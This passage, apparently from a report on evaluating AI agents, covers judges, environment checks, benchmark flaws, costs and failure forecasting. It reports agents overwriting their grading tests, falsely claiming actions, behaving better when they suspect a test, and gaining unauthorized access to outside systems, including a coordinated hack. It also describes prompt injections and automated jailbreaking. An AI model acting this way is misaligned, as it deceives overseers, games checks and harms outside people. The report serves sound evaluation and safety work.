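Tools helped most with spreadsheets, although that result comes from only 38 runs. On file tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools still marked about half of the failed runs as successful. Its F1 rose on those tasks because it marked 9% of successful runs as failed, down from 30% without tools.

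Most of the remaining errors came after the judge had inspected the evidence. On file tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 misread what a tool returned in 56% of its errors and reasoned wrongly from correct evidence in another 37%. In one run, the agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a new folder. The judge found that one copy of each file remained in the old folder, considered whether that was allowed, and passed the run. The benchmark's program required every copy to be moved, but the instruction is ambiguous, so the program's verdict is also open to question.

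In another run, the judge correctly concluded that a required file didn't exist, but the recorded verdict was a pass. The cause may have been a token limit or a fault in the code that extracts the verdict. Testers should therefore compare a sample of recorded verdicts with the judge's reasoning.

More reasoning effort didn't reliably raise scores. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 with low effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high. Allowing DeepSeek-V3.2 more rounds of tool use did raise its scores, especially when the original limit was low.

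Each extra check takes time and money. Because of its budget, AJ-Bench tested only two models with tools on the whole benchmark and four more on a subset. It also needed a separate cloud machine to replay each office run. You et al. add that delays accumulate when each check depends on the last, which makes agent judges poorly suited to monitoring an agent while it works. They also warn that tools expose the judge to prompt injection and let it cause side effects. The email assistant's judge should therefore work on a copy of the inbox and be unable to send anything.

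An agent judge's extra cost is easier to justify when the evidence it needs is missing from the material it was given. You et al. compared several agent judges with models trained to reason about fixed pairs of answers. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors, the best agent judge scored 83.7 and the best of the other models scored 73.9. On JudgeBench, which tests whether judges prefer the correct answer, the best agent judge scored 66.7, slightly below the other models' best of 67.7. In such tests, the judge already has the complete answers. For the email assistant, checking the sent folder helps when the trajectory is incomplete or the assistant's report may be false. It adds little if the trajectory already includes the full tool call that sent the code.

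## Programs that check the environment

A program can check the sent folder without a language model. The owner of the email assistant first builds a sandbox, an isolated copy of the inbox, calendar and files filled with invented data. Before each run, software resets the sandbox to the same starting state. It then gives the assistant a task, such as moving Thursday's budget meeting to Friday at 10:00, and lets the assistant call its tools until it finishes or reaches a limit. Afterwards, a program compares the result with a condition the owner wrote in advance, for example that the calendar has a budget meeting on Friday at 10:00 and none on Thursday.

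The condition can refer to the final state, the tool calls or both. The final state is enough to check the budget meeting, but some actions leave no trace in it. If the assistant opens a confidential message unrelated to its task, the inbox may look the same afterwards, and the action will appear only in the record of tool calls.

The reset can also fail. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write code for graphics chips. The benchmark left the correct answers in the chip's memory, where an agent's code could read them.

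### Separate checks for the user and the attacker

AgentDojo has one check for the user's task and another for the attacker's goal. In the task about appointments on a given day, the first check takes the agent's answer and copies of the office data from before and after the run, and returns true if the agent did what the user asked. When an attacker has planted an instruction in the calendar to send the user's Facebook security code to an outside address, the second check returns true if the agent sent the code there.

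With two verdicts, a run can end in four ways. The agent may answer the question and ignore the attacker, as the owner wants. It may answer the question and also send the code, and then the user notices nothing. It may send the code without answering, or do neither.

Debenedetti and colleagues therefore report three rates: how often the agent completes the user's task when there is no attack, how often it does so under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. An agent that does nothing would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, but the other two rates would show that it doesn't complete the user's tasks.

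An injection can also fail because the agent can't do what the attacker wants. Hofer and colleagues explain that AgentDojo tests for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent can't complete the task even when the user asks, its failure under attack isn't evidence that it resisted the injection.

### Why the verdicts are cheap to repeat

Once someone has written a condition, a program can check it almost instantly, and the same final state always gets the same verdict. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used AgentDojo's existing conditions to judge 13 models in all four environments. The agent runs still cost money, but no person or judge model had to read them. A tester who saves the final states and tool calls can also correct a faulty condition and regrade the runs without repeating them.

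Long attack searches benefit most from checks by a program, because an LLM judge's random mistakes accumulate over many attempts and a program doesn't make them. But if the condition it checks is wrong, a program can make the same mistake in every run.

### Flaws in widely used benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues studied 17 agent benchmarks and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of requirements for such benchmarks. It distinguishes two types of flaw. In the first, an agent can succeed at a task without the ability the benchmark is meant to test, or cannot succeed despite having it. In the second, the checker misreports whether the agent succeeded. The team applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks. Seven had the first type of flaw, seven had the second, and all ten fell short in how they reported their results.

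The table shows the largest effects the team measured in these benchmarks, plus one from CVE-Bench, the team's case study.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | An agent that does nothing passes tasks that are meant to be impossible | Such an agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, programming | Agents can overwrite the tests that grade them | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
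| KernelBench, graphics-chip code | The test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on websites | The condition looks for a command in a log, whether or not the command ran | Scores 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

These figures measure different things. The 100% for SWE-Lancer is the score an agent could get by cheating, while the KernelBench figure comes from rechecking code that agents had written. In OSWorld, 13 of 46 browser tasks (28%) broke, so the agent's score could have fallen by 28 points only if it would otherwise have passed all 13. On τ-bench, an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%, less than the agent that did nothing.

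Under the checklist, the condition for tasks that change stored data should accept every valid result, cover both the data that should change and the data that should stay the same, and be hard to meet by accident. For example, the assistant could move the budget meeting by editing it or by deleting it and creating a new one, so a check that looks for the original entry's ID would wrongly fail the second method. If the user asks for something impossible, the owner should require a reply that explains the problem as well as an unchanged calendar, since a crashed assistant would also leave the calendar unchanged.

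Testers can find many of these errors before they test a real agent. AgentDojo stores a correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so a tester can replay it and confirm that the check passes. The tester can also run an agent that does nothing, which should usually fail. Suspiciously good results are also worth checking. In CVE-Bench, agents succeeded at one kind of attack every time, which led Zhu and colleagues to find a shortcut through the test's internal network. Closing it lowered success rates by 10%.

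OSWorld's office tasks use scripts that compare the agent's files with a reference file. *AJ-Bench* reused runs from these tasks but checked every run by hand, because the scripts can miss details and unusual cases.

### Programs and judges compared with experts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how often programs and LLM judges agree with experts. It used 1,302 runs by four web-browsing agents on 351 tasks from five benchmarks. Six experts decided whether each run had succeeded. On a subset that two people labeled, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

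When the benchmarks' own programs passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. None of the 12 LLM judges reached 70% on this measure. But the programs recognized only 55.9% of the successful runs, while the judge with the highest precision, built on GPT-4o, recognized 83.1%. The programs often missed successful runs because they were too strict about wording. One question asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answered in a full sentence failed because the program accepted only the words "Acadia National Park".

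The table shows the success rates that each method gave the four agents on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The program got the ranking wrong because it underrated some agents more than others. It scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet 24 points too low but Qwen2.5-VL only four points too low, and it ranked Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o. The judge made the same ranking error by overrating Qwen2.5-VL.

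A safety tester cares most about failed runs that a grader passes. We can estimate this rate from Lù and colleagues' overall figures. If 30% of the runs succeeded, the programs would wrongly pass about 5% of the failed runs and the GPT-4o judge about 15%. One reason for the difference is that agents can mislead a judge. In one run, the agent claimed to have applied a search filter when it hadn't, and the judge accepted this claim. A program that inspects the filter doesn't depend on the agent's account.

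These results don't apply equally to every kind of check. The experts agreed with every pass the programs gave on a set of basic office-software tasks, but with only 25% of passes on AssistantBench, where agents search the live web. Checking whether an email went to a particular address should be more reliable than matching the wording of an answer. The LLM judges tested were also older models, and current ones would probably do better.

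### Harms nobody wrote a condition for

Even a correct check detects only what its condition describes. The owner can catch many other accidents, such as a deleted invoice, by requiring that nothing except the budget meeting changes. But this works only if the owner can list the allowed changes in advance. If the user asks the assistant to tidy the inbox, a huge number of results would be acceptable, and it is hard to write a condition that separates them from the bad ones.

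Other harms, such as a summary that leaves out an urgent message, don't appear in the stored data. A person or an LLM judge could look for these, but LLM judges also have trouble detecting unexpected harms. Lù and colleagues' experts also marked runs in which the agent took unnecessary actions that could have side effects. A judge built on GPT-4o mini found between 32% and 76% of these runs, depending on how much of the web page it received. But only about 7% of the runs it flagged were real cases, so a person checking its reports would have to read about 14 to find one.

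### Environments that a language model simulates

Building an environment takes work. Debenedetti and colleagues had to program 74 tools and fill four environments with data. ToolEmu, an earlier benchmark, avoids most of this work by having a language model write each tool's reply, so a tester can add a banking tool or a company database just by describing it.

An LLM that simulates the environment doesn't maintain its state reliably. Ordinary code that deletes an email removes it from the stored data, so later searches won't find it. A simulator has to keep track of the deletion and may list the email again 20 steps later. If only the conversation records what changed, a program also has little to inspect, so these tests usually need an LLM judge. Planted instructions could mislead both the judge and the simulator.

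Simulated tools can also produce replies that look fake. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has extended Petri with a tool that simulates more realistic workplaces, so that models are less likely to recognize a test. Realism also depends on the information given to the simulator. OpenAI's convincing replays of coding work used the original code and past tool results.

Testers can also use a language model to build the environment but not to run it. Debenedetti and colleagues had models write some of AgentDojo's emails and calendar entries, then inspected all of this text themselves. During a test, ordinary code handles the data, so the environment stays consistent and a program can check it.

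### Agents that suspect a test

Even a correct verdict is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in real use if the agent behaved well only because it recognized the test. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

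The 96% comes from a single test, and considering a possibility isn't the same as believing it. The figure also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work. To know that, we would need to know how often it has the same thought on tasks from real users. If that rate were also 96%, the thought would not be evidence that the model was being tested.

Models can also recognize a test without mentioning it. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and said so in 11% of interactions. A tester who only searches the output for mentions of being tested could therefore conclude that awareness is falling when it is rising.

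There is less evidence about how awareness of being tested changes behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude models were given a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

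Since only that line differed, it probably caused most of Fable 5.2's change. But peralice calls the work tentative. It used one environment and the change that seemed most revealing, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. Its cheating rate in other tests, such as the 4.1% that Gray Swan measured, may therefore be low partly because it can recognize planted shortcuts.

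Anthropic has checked the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model is aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, which means that the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. For Claude Opus 5.5, the share was 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. A tester could measure this by repeating the audits with the signs of a test removed and comparing the rates of misbehavior.

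### The software around the model

A test result depends on both the model and the software that runs it. This software supplies the standing instructions, formats tool outputs, limits the length of a run and may block some actions. For example, AgentDojo includes user tasks that take up to 18 tool calls. If the software stops an agent after 15, the agent will fail any task that needs more, however good the model is. The limit would also stop the longest attacks, making the model look more resistant than it is.

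These differences affect published comparisons. Debenedetti and colleagues gave Claude 3 models extra instructions that Anthropic recommended, and gave Llama 3 a special prompt for calling tools because it didn't support tool calls directly. This is fair if the aim is to get the best from each model, but the scores also reflect the prompts. Lù and colleagues instead ran all four agents through the same software with the same limits on text length. This makes the models easier to compare, but may favor those that suit the chosen settings.

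The environment's software can also interfere with an evaluation. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which agents couldn't complete tasks because of limits on how often they could contact WebArena's websites. Zhu and colleagues recommend stating the exact version of each tool and stopping the evaluation if an outside service fails, so that an outage doesn't count as the agent's mistake. The email assistant's owner should test it with the same instructions, tools and filters that customers will use, and repeat the test when any of these change.

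### Tests that reached real systems

A live internet connection makes a test more realistic, but it also lets a misbehaving agent harm people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

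AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, although it had turned on internet access deliberately. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In another test, made unsolvable by a configuration error, AISI found that a model had run code on an outside service to try to get into the testing system. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

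The incidents also show a limit of environment checks: a program can check whether the agent found the hidden data, but it can't inspect other people's computers. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of runs that might have had internet access. That search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, but found nothing else as serious. It would be simpler to have software stop the run and alert a person whenever the agent contacts any address outside the sandbox.

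In these incidents, a model may have behaved worse because it believed it was in a test. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic restarted its run from several points and changed the evidence about whether the surroundings were real. Making them look more real had little effect on the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, also found that the model often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real.

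For Mythos 5, that advice is convincing, because its stated belief explained so little of its behavior. Results for newer models are harder to interpret. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems.

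These tests also ran without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's products. Anthropic found that the filters used with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Separate filters in its coding software would have blocked two of them. With the filters on, a customer's risk would have been lower than the model's behavior alone suggests.

AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, and in October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The email assistant's owner would lose little by doing the same, since an invented inbox can contain everything the tasks need. An agent that researches topics on the web is harder to test offline, because a stored copy of the web contains only the pages someone saved. But that copy doesn't change between runs, so it also avoids the problem that broke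 OSWorld's browser tasks.

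## Comparing costs and dividing a fixed budget

The owner of the email assistant may have to pay to build a test, run the agent and get a verdict on each run. Dividing the total by the number of distinct failures found gives the cost per distinct failure. An approach can look cheap by one of these measures and expensive by another.

### The price of a run and of a verdict

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average. At that 2025 price, 6,000 runs would cost about $11,000, though the price of a run depends heavily on the model and the length of the task.

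For verdicts, Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, gives approximate ranges. Commey gathered them from earlier studies and did not measure them.

| Method | Price per 1,000 | Time | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1,000 or more | Days | The baseline |
| LLM judge | $10–50 | Hours | 0.70–0.85 |
| Automatic similarity to a reference answer (BERTScore) | $0.10 | Minutes | 0.40–0.60 |
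| Exact match with a reference answer | $0.01 | Seconds | – |

These prices are presumably for short outputs, since a dollar buys only two minutes from a grader who earns $30 an hour. At that wage, reading a run of 156 steps, which takes 39 minutes, would cost $19.50. Grading 6,000 such runs would cost $117,000, about ten times as much as running the agent.

Long runs also make an LLM judge more expensive. The leaderboard's logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, or 115,000 per run. If a judge read every token at $2 per million, each verdict would cost about 23 cents. That is more than four times the top of Commey's range, but an eighth of the average cost of a run.

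Set-up costs can reverse the ranking. Suppose the owner already has a sandbox, which every approach needs. Writing and testing the conditions that a program checks costs $20,000 for 400 tasks, preparing an LLM judge and checking it against human labels costs $2,000, and a rubric for human graders costs $500. If each verdict then costs $19.50 from a human, 23 cents from the judge and nothing from the program, human grading is cheapest for up to 77 runs, the judge from there to about 78,000 runs, and the program beyond that.

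The set-up costs are invented, but the example shows why a small team that considers only price might reasonably never write the program. Accuracy can justify writing it much sooner, especially for attacks, where a judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts.

### Investigating an incident

Explaining why agents misbehaved can take far more work than deciding whether they did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR took no payment from OpenAI.

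A METR post of October 14, 2026, on alignment assessments reportedly puts the cost of a six-day investigation at about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for calls to language models, and that of a two-month investigation at over $10 million. Before salaries, that is about $67,000 a day for the short investigation and more than $160,000 a day for the long one. A developer may be able to provide the credits for less than their face value.

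At the leaderboard's average price, $400,000 would pay for about 217,000 agent runs. Those runs could measure how often known failures occur, but they wouldn't show how a group of agents came to cooperate in an attack. The investigators also had to limit what they covered, so they concentrated on July 7 to 13 and left out earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

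### Dreadnode's "weeks to hours"

Automation can also reduce the time it takes to build attacks. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent that accepts a goal in ordinary language, then chooses the attacks, runs them, grades the responses and writes a report. They say it reduces weeks of work to hours.

The evidence is one test of Llama Scout, an older chat model, on 68 harmful or discriminatory goals. The agent made 674 attacks with a total of 7,727 attempts in about three hours, or about 43 attempts a minute, and the operator wrote no code. The target had no tools to call, so the test doesn't show how long the same work would take against an email assistant, which has to carry out a task on every attempt.

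The reported success rate of 85% is also too high. Only 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) produced a full jailbreak, in which the model complied with the harmful request, and another 20 produced partial compliance. Dividing the 573 "findings" by the 674 attacks gives 85%. Of those findings, 421 had medium or higher severity, which is also the total number of full and partial jailbreaks. The other 152, all of low severity, therefore appear to be refusals.

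Dheekonda and colleagues didn't time anyone doing the same assessment by hand, so the "weeks" in their comparison is not a measured figure. They acknowledge that they didn't compare the agent's choices with an expert's, and that a comprehensive assessment would take days. All three work for Dreadnode, which sells automated testing and is the company behind Crucible. Their case study makes it plausible that an operator can save much of the time spent assembling attacks. It gives no evidence that checking the results takes less time, and the 152 refusals suggest that the results need checking.

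### The price of a distinct failure

A developer who wants to fix an agent cares less about the price of a run than about the price of learning something new:

cost per distinct failure = (set-up + runs + verdicts + review) / number of distinct failures.

As with the competition's prize money, the comparison depends on which failures count as distinct. Suppose the owner spends $6,000 on 3,000 random requests and another $6,000 on attacks. The random requests produce 60 failed runs with six kinds of failure, such as invented appointments and missed deadlines. The attacks succeed in eight scenarios using two tricks, both of which leak private data.

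| What the owner counts | Random requests | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | $100 each | $750 each |
| Kinds of failure | $1,000 each | $3,000 each |
| Kinds that leak private data | None found | $3,000 each |

Random requests are cheaper by the first two measures, but only the attacks found the failures that could do the most damage. These numbers are invented, but real tests show similar reversals. AUTOPI's sweep used far less computing per attempt than CtH but about twice as much per scenario it broke. Dreadnode's test produced 401 jailbreaks, but at most 68 distinct failures if each goal counts once.

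These averages also don't show how quickly the cost of finding new failures rises. For random runs, the expected cost of finding the next new kind of failure is roughly the price of a run divided by the chance that a run reveals one. At $2 per run and a 2% chance, that is $100. If only one kind of failure has appeared exactly once in 3,000 runs, the Good-Turing estimate of that chance is one in 3,000, and the expected cost rises to about $6,000. By then, the owner should probably spend the money on something else.

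### What a clean test permits

Suppose the assistant passes every one of n randomly chosen requests. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 6,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.05%. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would have less than a 5% chance.

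A failure rate of 0.05% could still matter, because it would mean 50 failures a day if customers send the assistant 100,000 requests a day. A single failure in the 6,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.08%, so the owner wouldn't have to discard the test.

The bound holds only if the runs are independent and the requests represent those the assistant will receive. If the owner ran 1,200 requests five times each, and each request either always or never caused a failure, the repetitions would add no information and the bound would be 3/1,200, or 0.25%. Repetition helps find failures that happen only sometimes, but 6,000 different requests are better for bounding the overall rate.

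Grading errors also change the result. A grader that catches only half of the failures doubles the bound to 0.1%.

Small tests support much weaker claims about the failure rate. Commey suggests a practical minimum of 100 examples for an early product, including deliberate edge cases and attacks. If these were 100 random requests and all passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3%. But the edge cases and attacks make the set unrepresentative, so that bound doesn't apply to ordinary use.

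Such a set can still detect a large change. In one of Commey's experiments, a small Qwen model had to answer questions from supplied documents and cite them correctly. Adding generic rules to the user's prompt cut the number of passes from 26 out of 30 to 9. Thirty cases are plenty to show that the added rules lowered performance on that test, though they give little information about how often the model would fail with real users.

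A successful attack doesn't measure how often the assistant fails, so it doesn't contradict a random test that found no failures. The assistant could pass all 6,000 random requests and still leak a sign-in code to an attacker on the 40th try, because the random sample contained no email like the attacker's.

### Dividing 6,000 runs

The owner can spend the whole budget on random requests or keep some of it for attacks on the scenarios where a failure could do the most harm. The table assumes that no random run fails and that each attacked scenario gets up to 150 attempts. It counts only the scenarios the budget would cover if the agent withstood every attempt.

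| Random runs | Attack runs | 95% upper bound on the ordinary failure rate | Chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs | Scenarios attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0 | 0.05% | 45% | 0 |
| 4,500 | 1,500 | 0.07% | 36% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% | 20 |
| 1,500 | 4,500 | 0.2% | 14% | 30 |
| 0 | 6,000 | None | Unknown | 40 |

The full budget of 6,000 runs has a 45% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Splitting the budget in half lowers that chance to 26% and doubles the bound, but leaves 3,000 runs for at least 20 high-risk scenarios.

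Whether that trade is good depends on how much damage each kind of failure does. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs a customer $5, and the assistant handles a million requests a year. The looser bound allows up to 500 more failures a year, which would cost up to $2,500. A single stolen sign-in code could easily cost more, so an even split seems sensible for an assistant that reads strangers' email. There is less reason to spend half the budget on prompt injection when testing an agent that reads only its owner's files.

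The owner can choose scenarios by asking where an outsider can plant text and which of the agent's actions are hard to undo. Scenarios where the agent might send private data to a new address should come before those where it might mark an email as read. This method will miss dangers the owner hasn't thought of, which is another reason to keep some random runs.

The attacker can also divide the attack budget into two stages. The first could make ten attempts on each of 100 scenarios, using 1,000 runs, and the second could make 150 attempts on each of the 13 scenarios with the most promising near misses. This covers more scenarios than the even split in the table, but a scenario with no near misses after ten attempts may still be unsafe. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts will find the weakness only 40% of the time, while 150 will almost certainly find it.

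If 150 attempts on one scenario all fail, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 2% on the chance that another attempt succeeds. This estimate has the same limitations as the earlier calculation for 800 attempts.

Large developers also combine methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. The 6,000-run budget does not include monitoring, which may be the cheapest way to extend the budget. Customers already pay for the assistant's runs in deployment, so the owner pays only for the verdicts. However, a failure found this way has already affected somebody.

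### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some requests that pass a test may come closer to failing than others, and a count of zero failures doesn't show this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict failures in a deployment much larger than the test.

For each request in the test, the tester estimates the probability p that the model's response shows the unwanted behavior, called the elicitation probability, and converts it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The tester fits that line to the riskiest requests in the sample and extends it to rarer ones.

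Suppose the owner tests 1,000 requests and finds that one in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing a leak, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. As the requests become ten times rarer, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the straight line continues, the next tenfold step reduces it by another third.

| Share of requests | Chance of a leak on each run is at least | Source |
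|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Running each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly show no leak. Yet the forecast says that the riskiest of 100,000 requests has a chance of about 1.7%, and a customer who repeats that request often will probably see it happen. (A real forecast would fit the line to more than two points.)

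Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviors such as giving out dangerous chemical information and taking power-seeking actions. They found that it could predict behavior across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, for example from 1,000 to a million. In the tests on dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding whether a release needs more testing, but they are imprecise. Within that margin, a forecast of 1.7% could correspond to a measured value anywhere from 0.17% to 17%.

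The method assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as later requests, which a new feature could change. It also assumes that the pattern among the riskiest test requests continues for even riskier ones, which could fail for a rare type of request that behaves unlike anything in the sample. An adaptive attacker breaks both assumptions by searching for requests that succeed.

Small probabilities are also hard to measure for agents. With access to the model's word probabilities, a tester can directly calculate the chance of a specific short response. But an agent may reach the same harmful action by many routes, and estimating a one-in-a-million chance by repeated runs would take millions of runs. The owner could instead stop each run just after the assistant reads an email and calculate the probability that its next tool call sends out the sign-in code. This requires access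 to word probabilities and would miss leaks later in the run. For most owners with 6,000 runs, the 3/n bound is easier to obtain and rests on fewer assumptions.

### The approaches side by side

A budget has to fund at least one of the first three approaches in the table, which provide test situations, and at least one of the last three, which grade the agent's behavior. For the graders, coverage means the kinds of failure they can recognize.

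| Approach | Coverage | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs | Broad if the requests match current use, but likely to miss failures rarer than one in n | Gives a failure rate if the runs are independent and the grader is reliable | Low per common failure if logs and a sandbox exist; high per rare one |
| Targeted attacks | Few scenarios if each gets many attempts; more if the tester stops early | A success proves a weakness if the verdict is right; failed attempts mean little if the attacker is weak | Low per weakness if the agent is easy to break; high if most scenarios survive |
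| Stress tests without an attacker | As broad as the list of difficulties, which a model can extend if someone checks its tests | Good for comparing agents if all face the same scenarios; gives no rate for ordinary use | Low if a model can simulate the user and tools convincingly; higher if the test needs real software |
| Human graders | Can include unexpected harms if the rubric leaves room for comments | High if the runs are short and the evidence is complete; lower if graders must trace a long run's first mistake | Cheapest for a few dozen runs; expensive if there are thousands of long ones |
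| LLM judges | Any harm visible in the record, if the instructions describe it well enough | Adequate if people have checked the judge on similar runs; poor over many attempts if nobody confirms successes | A few cents if the output is short; more if the judge reads long runs or uses tools |
| Environment checks | Only harms with a written condition, and only if they leave a trace | High if the condition accepts every valid result and the agent can't tamper with it | Almost nothing per verdict once built; cheapest overall only if the owner reuses the checks many times |
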